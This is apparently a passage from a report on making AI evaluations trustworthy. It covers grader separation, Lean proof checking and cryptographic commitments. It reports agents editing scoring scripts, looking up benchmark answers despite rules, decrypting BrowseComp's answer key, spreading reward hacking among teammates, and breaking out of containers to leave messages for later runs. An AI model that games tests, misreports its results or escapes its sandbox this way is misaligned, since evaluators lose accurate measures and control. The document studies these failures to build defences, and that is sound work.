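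Kowalski and colleagues advise developers not to train models against activation monitors, since this may hide the problem instead of removing it. Keeping the probe out of $L$ may not be enough, because a developer that keeps adjusting its training until the probe stops raising alarms is also selecting for a low score, only more slowly. The probe is most informative when the developer uses it rarely and treats an alarm as a reason to investigate.

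## Automatic tests and computer-checked proofs

In an automatic test, a program runs the system's work and counts how much of it gives the right result. Unlike a probe's score, this count is meaningful without anyone having to decide what the direction $w$ represents. Companies and researchers compare coding agents mainly by such counts, but their trustworthiness depends on what the agent and the grader share.

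### From task to reported number

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from DeepSWE as its running example. DeepSWE is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) for long programming jobs. In this task, an agent has to extend a small scripting language called ABS so that programs can pick out every second character of a text. For example, "abcdef" should become "ace".

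The agent receives the instructions and a working environment, usually a container, which is a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. It edits the language's source code there, and the files as they stand when it stops are its submission. The benchmark's software then builds the modified language, runs it on a list of expressions and compares the results with expected values such as "ace". A task counts as solved if every test passes, and the reported score is the share of tasks solved.

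Ideally, the agent could affect that number only through the quality of its code. But testing a program usually means running it, so the agent's code still runs after the agent has stopped. If the tests run in the agent's own container, that code may be able to change the tests, the tools they use and the test report. Changing any of these is fabrication, because the record shows a pass even though ABS still can't do what the task asked. Shared files may also contain the expected values, and a shared network may give access to a published solution. Copying an answer is closer to steering, because the output is correct and only the conclusion about the agent's ability is wrong.

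Running the tests in a new container closes only some of these routes. The standard software for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, uses a new container, but it takes the verdict from a log that the agent's code can influence while the tests run. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers work on the command line, runs its tests in the same container where the agent worked.

### Flaws in ten benchmarks

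*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing system that directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark's software for weaknesses and then get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The agent may use only the information and actions that a model would have in a normal run. It came close to a perfect score on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and two versions of SWE-bench. It scored below 90% only on AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task.

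The audit found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. Three are failures of separation, where the agent shares an environment with the grader, has permissions it doesn't need, or can reach the correct answers. Another three are failures of trust, where the grader runs code the agent wrote, relies on output the agent could influence, or passes the agent's text to a model judge without guarding against instructions hidden in it. The other two are weak tests, which look for keywords or check something easier than the task.

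Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Shared environments were among the less common flaws, but each one typically exposed every task. The number of flaws in a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how easy it is to cheat.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Those four already separated the agent's code from the grader better, and three rounds of attack and repair brought their share of vulnerable tasks below 10%, and to zero in two of them. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack; a stronger attacker might find one. In the other benchmarks, the agent's code could get around each repair because it still ran alongside the grader. Wang and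 colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a new design.

### How often agents cheat

BenchJack was told to cheat, so its scores show what is possible, not what agents ordinarily do. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents told only to improve a machine-learning model's score, for instance at classifying images. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including the script that calculated the score. They could cheat by changing that script or by reading the held-out test data during training.

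Each run had no protection, a locked evaluator, blocked test data, or both protections. A locked evaluator calculated the score with a clean copy of the script from outside the workspace. Atinafu and Cohen first ran a scripted attacker that tried both ways of cheating. Without protection, both worked in every run. Each protection alone stopped one but never the other, and using them together stopped both.

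The ordinary agents tampered with the evaluator in 50% of runs when they could, and never read the test data. Locking the evaluator cut the rate of compromised scores from 50% to zero, but made the median run 25 to 31% longer. The drop to zero follows from the design and doesn't show that the agents became more honest, since an agent can still edit its own copy of the evaluation script without affecting the score.

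The 50% is harder to interpret. The models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, both much weaker than today's leading models, and any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, even if the model made it out of confusion. Atinafu and Cohen also split the runs equally between two agent designs, so the 50% could be an average of one design that edited the script nearly every time and another that almost never did.

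Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark. In each puzzle, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". A model judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then searched all the transcripts for cheating.

When given no instructions about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them without cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in 0.3 to 3.4% of the transcripts they examined, partly because they defined cheating more narrowly. Kouremetis and colleagues counted as cheating any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if it found no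 solution.

In this study, the software that checked the flag ran outside the agent's environment. That didn't help much, because 96.4% of the cheating instances involved web searches, and a flag from a published solution is just as correct as one from a successful attack. Whether searching is cheating when nobody has forbidden it is debatable, but the score is still misleading for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do alone.

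When the instructions banned such shortcuts, the share of passes that involved cheating fell to 14.7%, and a stricter warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut it to 5.9%. Under the stricter warning, seven models that hadn't previously searched their own environment for the flag began to do so. In seven cases a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

The share of puzzles that models solved without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the milder instruction and 34.4% with the stricter one. Some models had evidently been looking up answers they could have worked out themselves. Removing cheated passes from a score therefore gives only a lower limit on ability. The evaluator can get a clearer measure by closing the shortcut and running the test again.

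### Cheating among agents

In Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could honestly submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated by writing such code.

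Agents in teams of 4 or 16 could read a file listing their teammates' earlier submissions and whether each had been accepted. In the first round 33% cheated, but the file was still empty, so they could not have copied this from teammates. The early increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

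From the second round on, the file showed teammates' submissions. It listed any code that passed the tests, including cheats, as accepted, so agents could see that cheating worked. Vaid found that cheating also spread from one agent to another.

An evaluator who lets agents see one another's results therefore can't treat each agent as a separate observation. If the conduct of $n$ agents has an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information about the typical rate of cheating as

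$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 16 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. A cheating rate measured on isolated agents may also be far too low for the same model working in a team.

### Separating the agent from the grader

Privilege separation is an old computer security technique for programs that can't trust each other. It gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Houlamy and colleagues apply it to benchmarks in a framework called SplitBench. In the ABS example, after the agent stops, SplitBench copies only the agent's changes to the language's source code onto a fresh copy of the original environment. In this new environment, which has no network access, a small program runs the modified language on "abcdef" and returns the output. A trusted grader elsewhere holds the expected value, "ace", and compares the output with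 it.

The grader reads only the returned values, so a pass reported by the agent's code has no effect, even if that code has taken over the whole test environment. To forge the values, the code would have to produce the right answers to questions it first receives during the test. Blind guessing on $k$ independent questions with $m$ equally likely answers each succeeds with probability $m^{-k}$. For ten questions with four possible answers each, the probability is about one in a million, but a single question whose obvious answer is "error" gives hardly any protection.

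Existing benchmarks can adopt the design without new tasks. AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE at a median cost of about $10 each. The original and converted graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, and in five of the 18 disagreements the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. The agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

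Houlamy and colleagues then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. In the hardest version, the model could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attempts and passed 42. None of these passes came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. In 33 cases, the original tests were too weak. One such test checked only that the correct number appeared somewhere in a file, so a file containing millions of numbers would pass. Five passes relied on answers that were already public, and one on a mistake in the conversion. In the other three, the model's code produced acceptable output without the requested feature, in one case by passing the work to an existing library.

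Separation protects the comparison but doesn't improve the tests themselves. Hiding the answer keys would deal with the public answers, but weak tests would still need to be written better. SplitBench also relies on the original test software's results for most regression tests, which check that old features still work. It can't grade tasks that require a running service or a particular speed.

The trial had its own limits. Opus 5.5 had also done and reviewed the conversions, so it may have missed the same weaknesses each time. It was also instructed not to break out of the container. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got past the network controls through a package server they were allowed to use, and exploited an operating system flaw to take control of the underlying machine. Earlier, agents had used that server's shared credentials to leave messages for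 later runs. SplitBench depends on containers holding, which becomes harder to rely on as agents get better at hacking.

### Proofs a computer can check

For some work, an evaluator can avoid running the author's code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes an enormous number of steps, so a computer does the checking. For this, mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write both theorems and their proofs.

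Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type. Suppose $h$ is a proof that $P$ implies $Q$, and $p$ is a proof of $P$. One of Lean's rules then allows

$$\frac{h : P \to Q \qquad p : P}{h\,p : Q}$$

which means that applying $h$ to $p$ gives a proof of $Q$. If $p$ turns out to prove something other than $P$, the step fails. A small program called the kernel works through the whole expression in this way and accepts it only if every part fits. The software that helps write proofs can be as large and unreliable as its makers like, because its output still has to pass the kernel.

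A computer-checked proof doesn't depend on its author's honesty, because it contains all the evidence for its theorem. To deceive a sound kernel, an author would have to supply an expression that follows all the rules, and any such expression is a real proof. Tests give weaker evidence about a coding agent's submission, because we have to run the code to find out what it does, and a finite set of tests can miss the case that fails.

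### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, whose zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. In Lean it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\;\; s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for all } n \in \mathbb{N},\;\; s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

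The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody could have read that in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certificate rests on four findings: the formal statement is right, the files compile, they prove exactly that statement, and the proof is valid.

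The statement came from Mathlib, not from Alpöge and Claude. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. For the certificate, the community put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's files.

The final checks used an export of the proof, a plain list of its steps with no code that could run. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, so checking the original files alone would have exposed the checker to the author's code. The export solves the same problem as SplitBench's separate grader. It also let people use checkers that others had written in different programming languages.

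*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the results of many of these checks on the day of the release. All the files compiled under version 4.33.1 of Lean and Mathlib, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. Two independent kernels, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the full export, nanoda after 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche could handle it.

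The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's files prove five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland checked all five, and so did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. By the next day, six kernels had accepted this version in Rubinstein's check.

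Claude also helped with the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, and Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision. This would be a serious weakness for most signals, because the evaluated system would be helping to produce its own score. But here, anyone with a large enough computer can download the export and repeat the check with a different program. Dozens of people compiled the original files and got the same export, so someone would soon have discovered a false report from one machine.

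### What still needs human care

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for readers of such proofs, shows how easily one can misstate Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A version for all natural numbers looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove that version, but a statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it may exist.

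Some statements take a lot of reading to check. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Sometimes the Lean code was never meant to prove a paper's main theorem. In October, OpenAI released Lean files with about 290 mathematics papers, and for around 38 of the papers the files did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not said that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it.

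The written argument may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, and it may change the meaning to make it compile. The theorem in Lean is still true, but the check then doesn't support the argument in the paper. The Riemann certificate avoids this problem because it concerns only the Lean proof.

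Axioms are easier to inspect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. This matters because an author could add an axiom that assumes the result, and the kernel would accept whatever followed from it. Alpöge's five theorems depend on three axioms, all standard in Lean: one treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns treating related objects as the same. A person still has to judge whether these axioms are acceptable, but mathematicians had accepted them long before this proof.

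The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda. The "disproof" had exploited a separate bug in each (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

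Lawrence Paulson, in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a kernel. De Moura replies, in effect, that the second checker still helped, because the false proof needed two different bugs. If two checkers wrongly accept a random faulty proof with probabilities $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and their errors are independent, both accept it with probability $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. But a capable AI system that wants to deceive them can search for a proof that exploits both bugs, in which case the risk is much higher than $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$.

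Lean's developers have responded by proving that checkers are correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a theorem that everything accepted by one checker, con-leche, has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The argument is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the theorem, and a bug in the compiler used to build con-leche could still cause errors. A translation of con-leche into another programming language, con-ron, reduces the compiler risk because the two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

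Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found such a bug outside the kernel. It made Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, appear to accept a nonsensical proof. Checking the export with nanoda, which uses a different programming language and compiler from Lean, guards against this kind of error. The danger from AI systems seems mostly potential so far. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

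### Theorems about alignment

A formal proof comes closer than any other signal so far to being impossible for its author to fabricate, so a proof that a model is aligned would be very useful. Stating such a theorem requires formal definitions of both the model and behaving as people intend. The model's weights are a fixed list of numbers, and what it calculates from any text is mathematically well defined, even if proving anything about it would be extremely hard. But nobody can supply a formal definition of behaving as people intend.

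The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line because Mathlib already defines complex numbers, zeros and the zeta function, along with more than 100,000 other things. No comparable library defines harm, consent or honesty. Given time, experts can agree on what a mathematical sentence means, but people disagree about what they want from an AI system even in situations they have thought about, and they have no settled view on most other situations.

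con-leche shows that people can prove a useful property of a program that an AI system wrote, when the property is precise. In principle, developers could do the same for the software around a model, for example by proving that no output from a test environment can change a stored score. Such a proof would make the evaluation more trustworthy, but it would provide no evidence about the model's aims.

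Theorems about a model's own behaviour would have to use substitutes for alignment, and these could miss harmful behaviour, as a weak test can. For example, a model could provably never produce any sentence on a forbidden list and still do the same harm in other words. A correct proof also reveals nothing about the intentions of the system that wrote it, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if it came from a model trying to deceive its checkers.

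## Cryptographic commitments and tamper-evident records

A Lean proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so it doesn't matter who stored it or who saw it first. The value of most evaluation records, however, depends on who had access to them. An answer key is useful only if the evaluated system hasn't seen it, and a forecast is useful only if the forecaster can't rewrite it afterwards. Cryptography can hide a record and show whether anyone has changed it.

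### How a hash commitment works

A commitment is a published string that fixes a hidden message, so that its author can reveal the message later but can't change it. The usual tool is a hash function $H$, a public procedure that turns any message into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). The same message always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a very different one.

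To commit to a message $m$, the author picks a long random string $r$ and publishes

$$c = H(r, m).$$

Later, the author publishes $r$ and $m$. Anyone can then recalculate $H(r,m)$ and check that it equals $c$.

The commitment is *hiding* if nobody can learn anything about $m$ from $c$. It is *binding* if the author can't find another random string $r'$ and a different message $m'$ with $H(r',m') = c$. Such pairs must exist, because there are far more possible messages than 256-bit strings, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256. Trial and error would take about $2^{128}$ attempts (roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$).

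The random string is necessary because many messages are easy to guess. Suppose an evaluator seals the answer to a yes-or-no question by publishing $H(\text{yes})$. Anyone can calculate $H(\text{yes})$ and $H(\text{no})$ and see which one matches. With a secret 256-bit $r$ in the hash, a guesser would also have to find $r$, which is infeasible. A 20-bit $r$ would be too short, because it has only about a million possible values and a laptop can try them all in seconds.

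The format also has to show where $r$ ends and $m$ begins. If a forecaster joins the random string "831" to the forecast "5%", the hash covers "8315%". The forecaster could later claim that the random string was "83" and the forecast was "15%". Giving $r$ a fixed length prevents this.

### Who commits, and to what

An evaluator can make a cryptographic commitment to the answers before the test. The commitment is hiding, so the evaluated system can't copy the answers from it, and binding, so the evaluator can't change them after seeing what the system wrote.

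When a forecaster commits to a prediction, binding matters more than hiding, because the forecaster is the one with a reason to change it. Hiding also helps, since a public forecast can influence other forecasters or even the event. Someone still has to score the prediction once the outcome is known.

A developer can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights before a test. Anyone who later has access to the weights, such as a government institute, can confirm that the released model is the one the evaluator tested. But the same weights can behave differently with another system prompt, other safeguards or more compute, so the commitment should cover those settings too.

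Binding stops someone from changing a message after committing to it, but it doesn't limit how many messages they can commit to. With ten yes-or-no questions, a forecaster could publish 1,024 commitments, one for every possible set of answers, and open only the correct one. A developer could do the same with test results. The defence is to register every commitment publicly and treat unopened ones as failures.

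The same problem arises without any cryptography. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI solutions to open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The benchmark fixes a list of 68 open problems in advance and gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none. A reader who saw only the two solutions would not know how often the models failed.

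### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI systems on ten questions from their own research that they had already answered (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The answers had never appeared online, in talks or in any public forum. The group posted them in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Until then, the AI systems could search the internet freely, because the answers weren't there in readable form.

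The encryption protected the answers, but readers had to rely on the participants for much of what they would want to know about the results. Anyone could enter and run their own system. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the organisers did not officially verify the results and that nobody could independently check whether people had helped the systems.

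OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives a frank account of such help. The company ran an unreleased model with what it calls limited human supervision. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. For some problems, they asked it to expand a proof after expert feedback, or picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training. It could solve two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. The results therefore didn't all come from one fixed model, and a commitment to the model's weights would have made that obvious.

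OpenAI believed at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had thought its proof for problem 2 was correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. An answer key alone can't show whether a proof is correct, because a theorem may have many valid proofs and an expert has to read each one. The February round had no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

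The organisers changed the procedure for the second batch (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They kept the questions as well as the answers private and ran every test themselves. Each system had to consist of code that called publicly available models. The organisers started it on a fresh rented computer, gave it all ten problems at once, and allowed it 24 hours without further human input. They gave the solutions random animal names and sent each one to two or three of 30 expert referees. Afterwards they published the problems, solutions, logs, code and referee reports.

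The organisers' own comparison lists the AI systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The "near" seems right, because the models still ran on their developers' servers, so the organisers could record the responses but not see how the servers produced them.

Four systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. No system made substantial progress on one problem, in metric geometry. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, combined several companies' models. Castelvecchi gives its score as six, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven, and four or five for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The ranges reflect borderline cases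 between minor and major revisions, which still required human judgement despite the better control over the test. Referees had to decide whether they were confident enough in an expert's ability to repair a gap that the repair would not need checking.

Each problem's author also wrote in advance how new and how difficult the solution was. This works like a forecaster's commitment, because the author can't see a machine's proof and then decide that the problem was easy all along. Richard Schwartz, who contributed problem 2, wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting a proof he had already published for a similar problem.

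In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch. The best system solved nine of ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, run without additional software, solved seven. In the previous batch, the same system had solved seven and OpenAI's older ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved five. The organisers had also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so that a system would do better to give no answer.

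Tests like this take a lot of human time. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few suitable questions a year, and nobody can reuse a question once it is public.

### Private test sets

An evaluator can reuse questions by never publishing them. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred advanced math problems, and IMProofBench, which tests research-level proofs, are both almost entirely private, so the public has to trust whoever holds the files. According to Abouzaid and colleagues' February paper, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI has all the solutions. Outsiders can't tell from the scores whether a developer that holds part of an answer key has used it.

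An evaluator can use a commitment to hide the answers but not the questions, because the evaluated system has to read them, usually on a company's computers. When the First Proof group tried out its February questions, it switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

For the second batch, the group did its trial runs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, using a setting under which providers are supposed to keep no data. TrustList's *OpenRouter drops three AI inference providers after research showed leaked prompts* shows that such promises can fail. It describes an investigation that planted secrets in about two million prompts and later found that some had leaked. OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (connections to particular models) from its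 no-retention list. Nothing suggests that the leaks affected First Proof, which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids the custody problem by using questions that nobody has answered. Lean checks any proof, so the evaluator needs no answer key. The method works only where a program can check an answer without a known solution, and some answers may already be in the literature, unnoticed.

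### The published key of BrowseComp

BrowseComp, the test of web research on which Claude Opus 4.6 went looking for the answers, shows how encryption can fail without anyone breaking it. The benchmark's files were public, with the answers encrypted by a method called XOR. This combines each bit of the message $m$ with a bit of a key $k$, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Doing it again with the same key restores the message:

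$$c = m \oplus k, \qquad m = c \oplus k.$$

For example, if the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the encrypted text is 1101. Anyone with the key can turn 1101 back into 1011, and BrowseComp's key was in its public source code.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model exploited this in a setup where several copies of it worked together. After hundreds of failed searches on one question, it began to treat the question as a possible benchmark item. It went through benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then found the key in the code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy of the file on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

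The model succeeded by decrypting the answer on two of the 1,266 tasks. It confirmed one answer with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more tasks but failed for technical reasons, such as the file format. Anthropic did not classify this as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search.

Anthropic later corrected the scores in the model's system card. An improved check flagged 11 answers in the multi-agent setup, at most two of which involved decryption. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those 11 tasks again. The model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent setup, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had also marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have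 fallen to 85.94%. The corrected scores are reliable only if Anthropic found every case.

Encryption with a published key doesn't hide answers from a system that can look for the key. It keeps readable answers out of search results and training data, which was useful protection when models couldn't write and run their own decryption programs. First Proof's encryption worked in February because the organisers kept the key private until the release.

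Replacing the encrypted answers with hashes would not have fully fixed BrowseComp either. To let anyone grade a model, the benchmark would have to publish each $r$ along with its hash. An agent could then test guesses against the hash until one matched, and many of the answers are short enough to guess from a list of candidates.

### Records that show tampering

Commitments suit a single message, such as an answer or a forecast. Evaluations also produce long records over hours or weeks and involve software and models that outsiders can't inspect. Four related methods can help in these cases.

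An append-only log is a record that people can add to but can't alter without others noticing. A simple version gives each entry $e_i$ a hash that also covers the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

The latest hash then commits to the entire history. If an agent alters entry 50 of 1,000, it has to recalculate 951 hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The log is therefore useful only if somebody else already has a later hash to compare. Computing the hashes is easy, but finding independent parties who will keep copies is harder. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to catch falsely issued website certificates. In AI evaluation, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) comes close. It publishes the systems' logs through GitHub, where the underlying software, Git, links each version of a project to the previous one by hash. This protects the logs once they are published,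 but not during the test.

A digital signature proves that whoever holds a particular private key approved an exact file. Signing takes almost no computing, but the signer must keep the key from everyone else, including any agent being tested. Some publishers sign the files of their AI models so that evaluators can check they have the genuine weights. Signing a test report would be just as easy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that a browser uses a signature to check that a website is authentic, so readers of online system cards already rely on signatures indirectly. That check shows where the page came from, but not whether the company has changed it since publishing it.

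Attested hardware is a processor that can produce signed evidence of which software it is running. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how a journal app uses it to protect private text. Before sending anything to the company's rented server, the app checks AMD's signature on a report from the processor, a fresh signed statement of what the machine loaded when it started, and evidence from the graphics processor, which it compares with NVIDIA's records. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. An evaluator could use the same method to show that a particular test program ran on a particular set of weights. This would hide the private questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, which would largely solve the problem of sending questions to the company under test. The method requires special hardware, and everyone has to trust the chip makers and hope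 that nobody has compromised the chip. Researchers have built prototypes for AI audits, but commercial services like the journal app mainly protect users' data.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration involves a colour-blind person holding two balls, one red and one green. Behind their back, they either swap the balls or don't, then show them and ask which they did. Someone who sees the colours always knows, while someone who can't has to guess. After 20 correct answers, the chance of lucky guessing is about one in a million, and the colour-blind person still doesn't know which ball is red. For an AI evaluation, the statement would be that there are weights $w$ and a random string $r$ such that

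$$H(r,w) = c \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(w, T) = s,$$

where $c$ is the developer's commitment to its model, $T$ the test and $s$ the claimed score. The developer could prove this without showing anyone the weights. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs, mostly for models much smaller than today's leading ones, because producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Long agent tasks are harder still. The proof covers only the calculation, so it can't show that a web page the agent read was genuine.

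### When models attack the cryptography

The last three methods usually depend on mathematics that AI systems are learning to attack. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the attack lowers the security of one version from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, which makes forging a signature about a million times easier. Forgery is still impractical, and no product in use relied on HAWK.

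On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

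Three days earlier, the US government had warned of such discoveries. Robinson (2026) reports in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* that the National Security Agency singled out firmware signatures (which protect a device's built-in software) and hardware roots of trust, because these can be hard or impossible to replace after purchase. Attested hardware depends on both. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, thinks the warning means that a widely used family of signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves is probably broken or much weaker than people believed. The agency has not confirmed this. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of one such type on 15 March 2027, according to Robinson (2026) in *Post-quantum deadlines scatter from 2027 to 2035 after AI labs report cryptography*.

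A digital signature can stop being reliable evidence years after someone made it. A forger who breaks a signature scheme in 2028 can sign a false test report dated 2026, and nobody can tell from the signature that it is fake. If other people had copied a hash of the real report in 2026, the forgery's hash would not match their copies.

Hash commitments are probably safer. Aumasson doesn't expect language models to break symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, and notes that Mythos Preview found no attack on the full version of the most common one. Hash functions are similar to these ciphers in many ways, so the argument may apply to them too. The new standards that both companies recommend also mainly replace other kinds of algorithm. Still, the AI systems that find such attacks are among those being evaluated.

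### A sealed record can be false

All these methods show only that a record has not changed since someone sealed it, not that it was true when sealed. If the coding agent that claimed to have fixed the missing database tables had signed its report and put a hash of it in a public log, the report would still have been wrong, even though it was genuine and unaltered.

The BrowseComp scores show the same limit, even though no model made a false statement. A hash of the first system card would prove that Anthropic originally published 86.81%, but the later figure of 86.57% is more accurate.

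Sealing the record earlier helps somewhat. If a monitoring program signs each reading immediately, an agent has no time to edit it before it is sealed. But if the agent has already swapped the diamond in the vault for a lookalike, the program will sign a false reading that the diamond is still there.

A cryptographic commitment stops a system from changing its account when new evidence appears. An agent that has committed to "the repair works" can't claim after the first crash report that it had warned of problems. To use this, an evaluator needs evidence that arrives after the commitment and that the agent doesn't control.

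## Forecasts settled by later events

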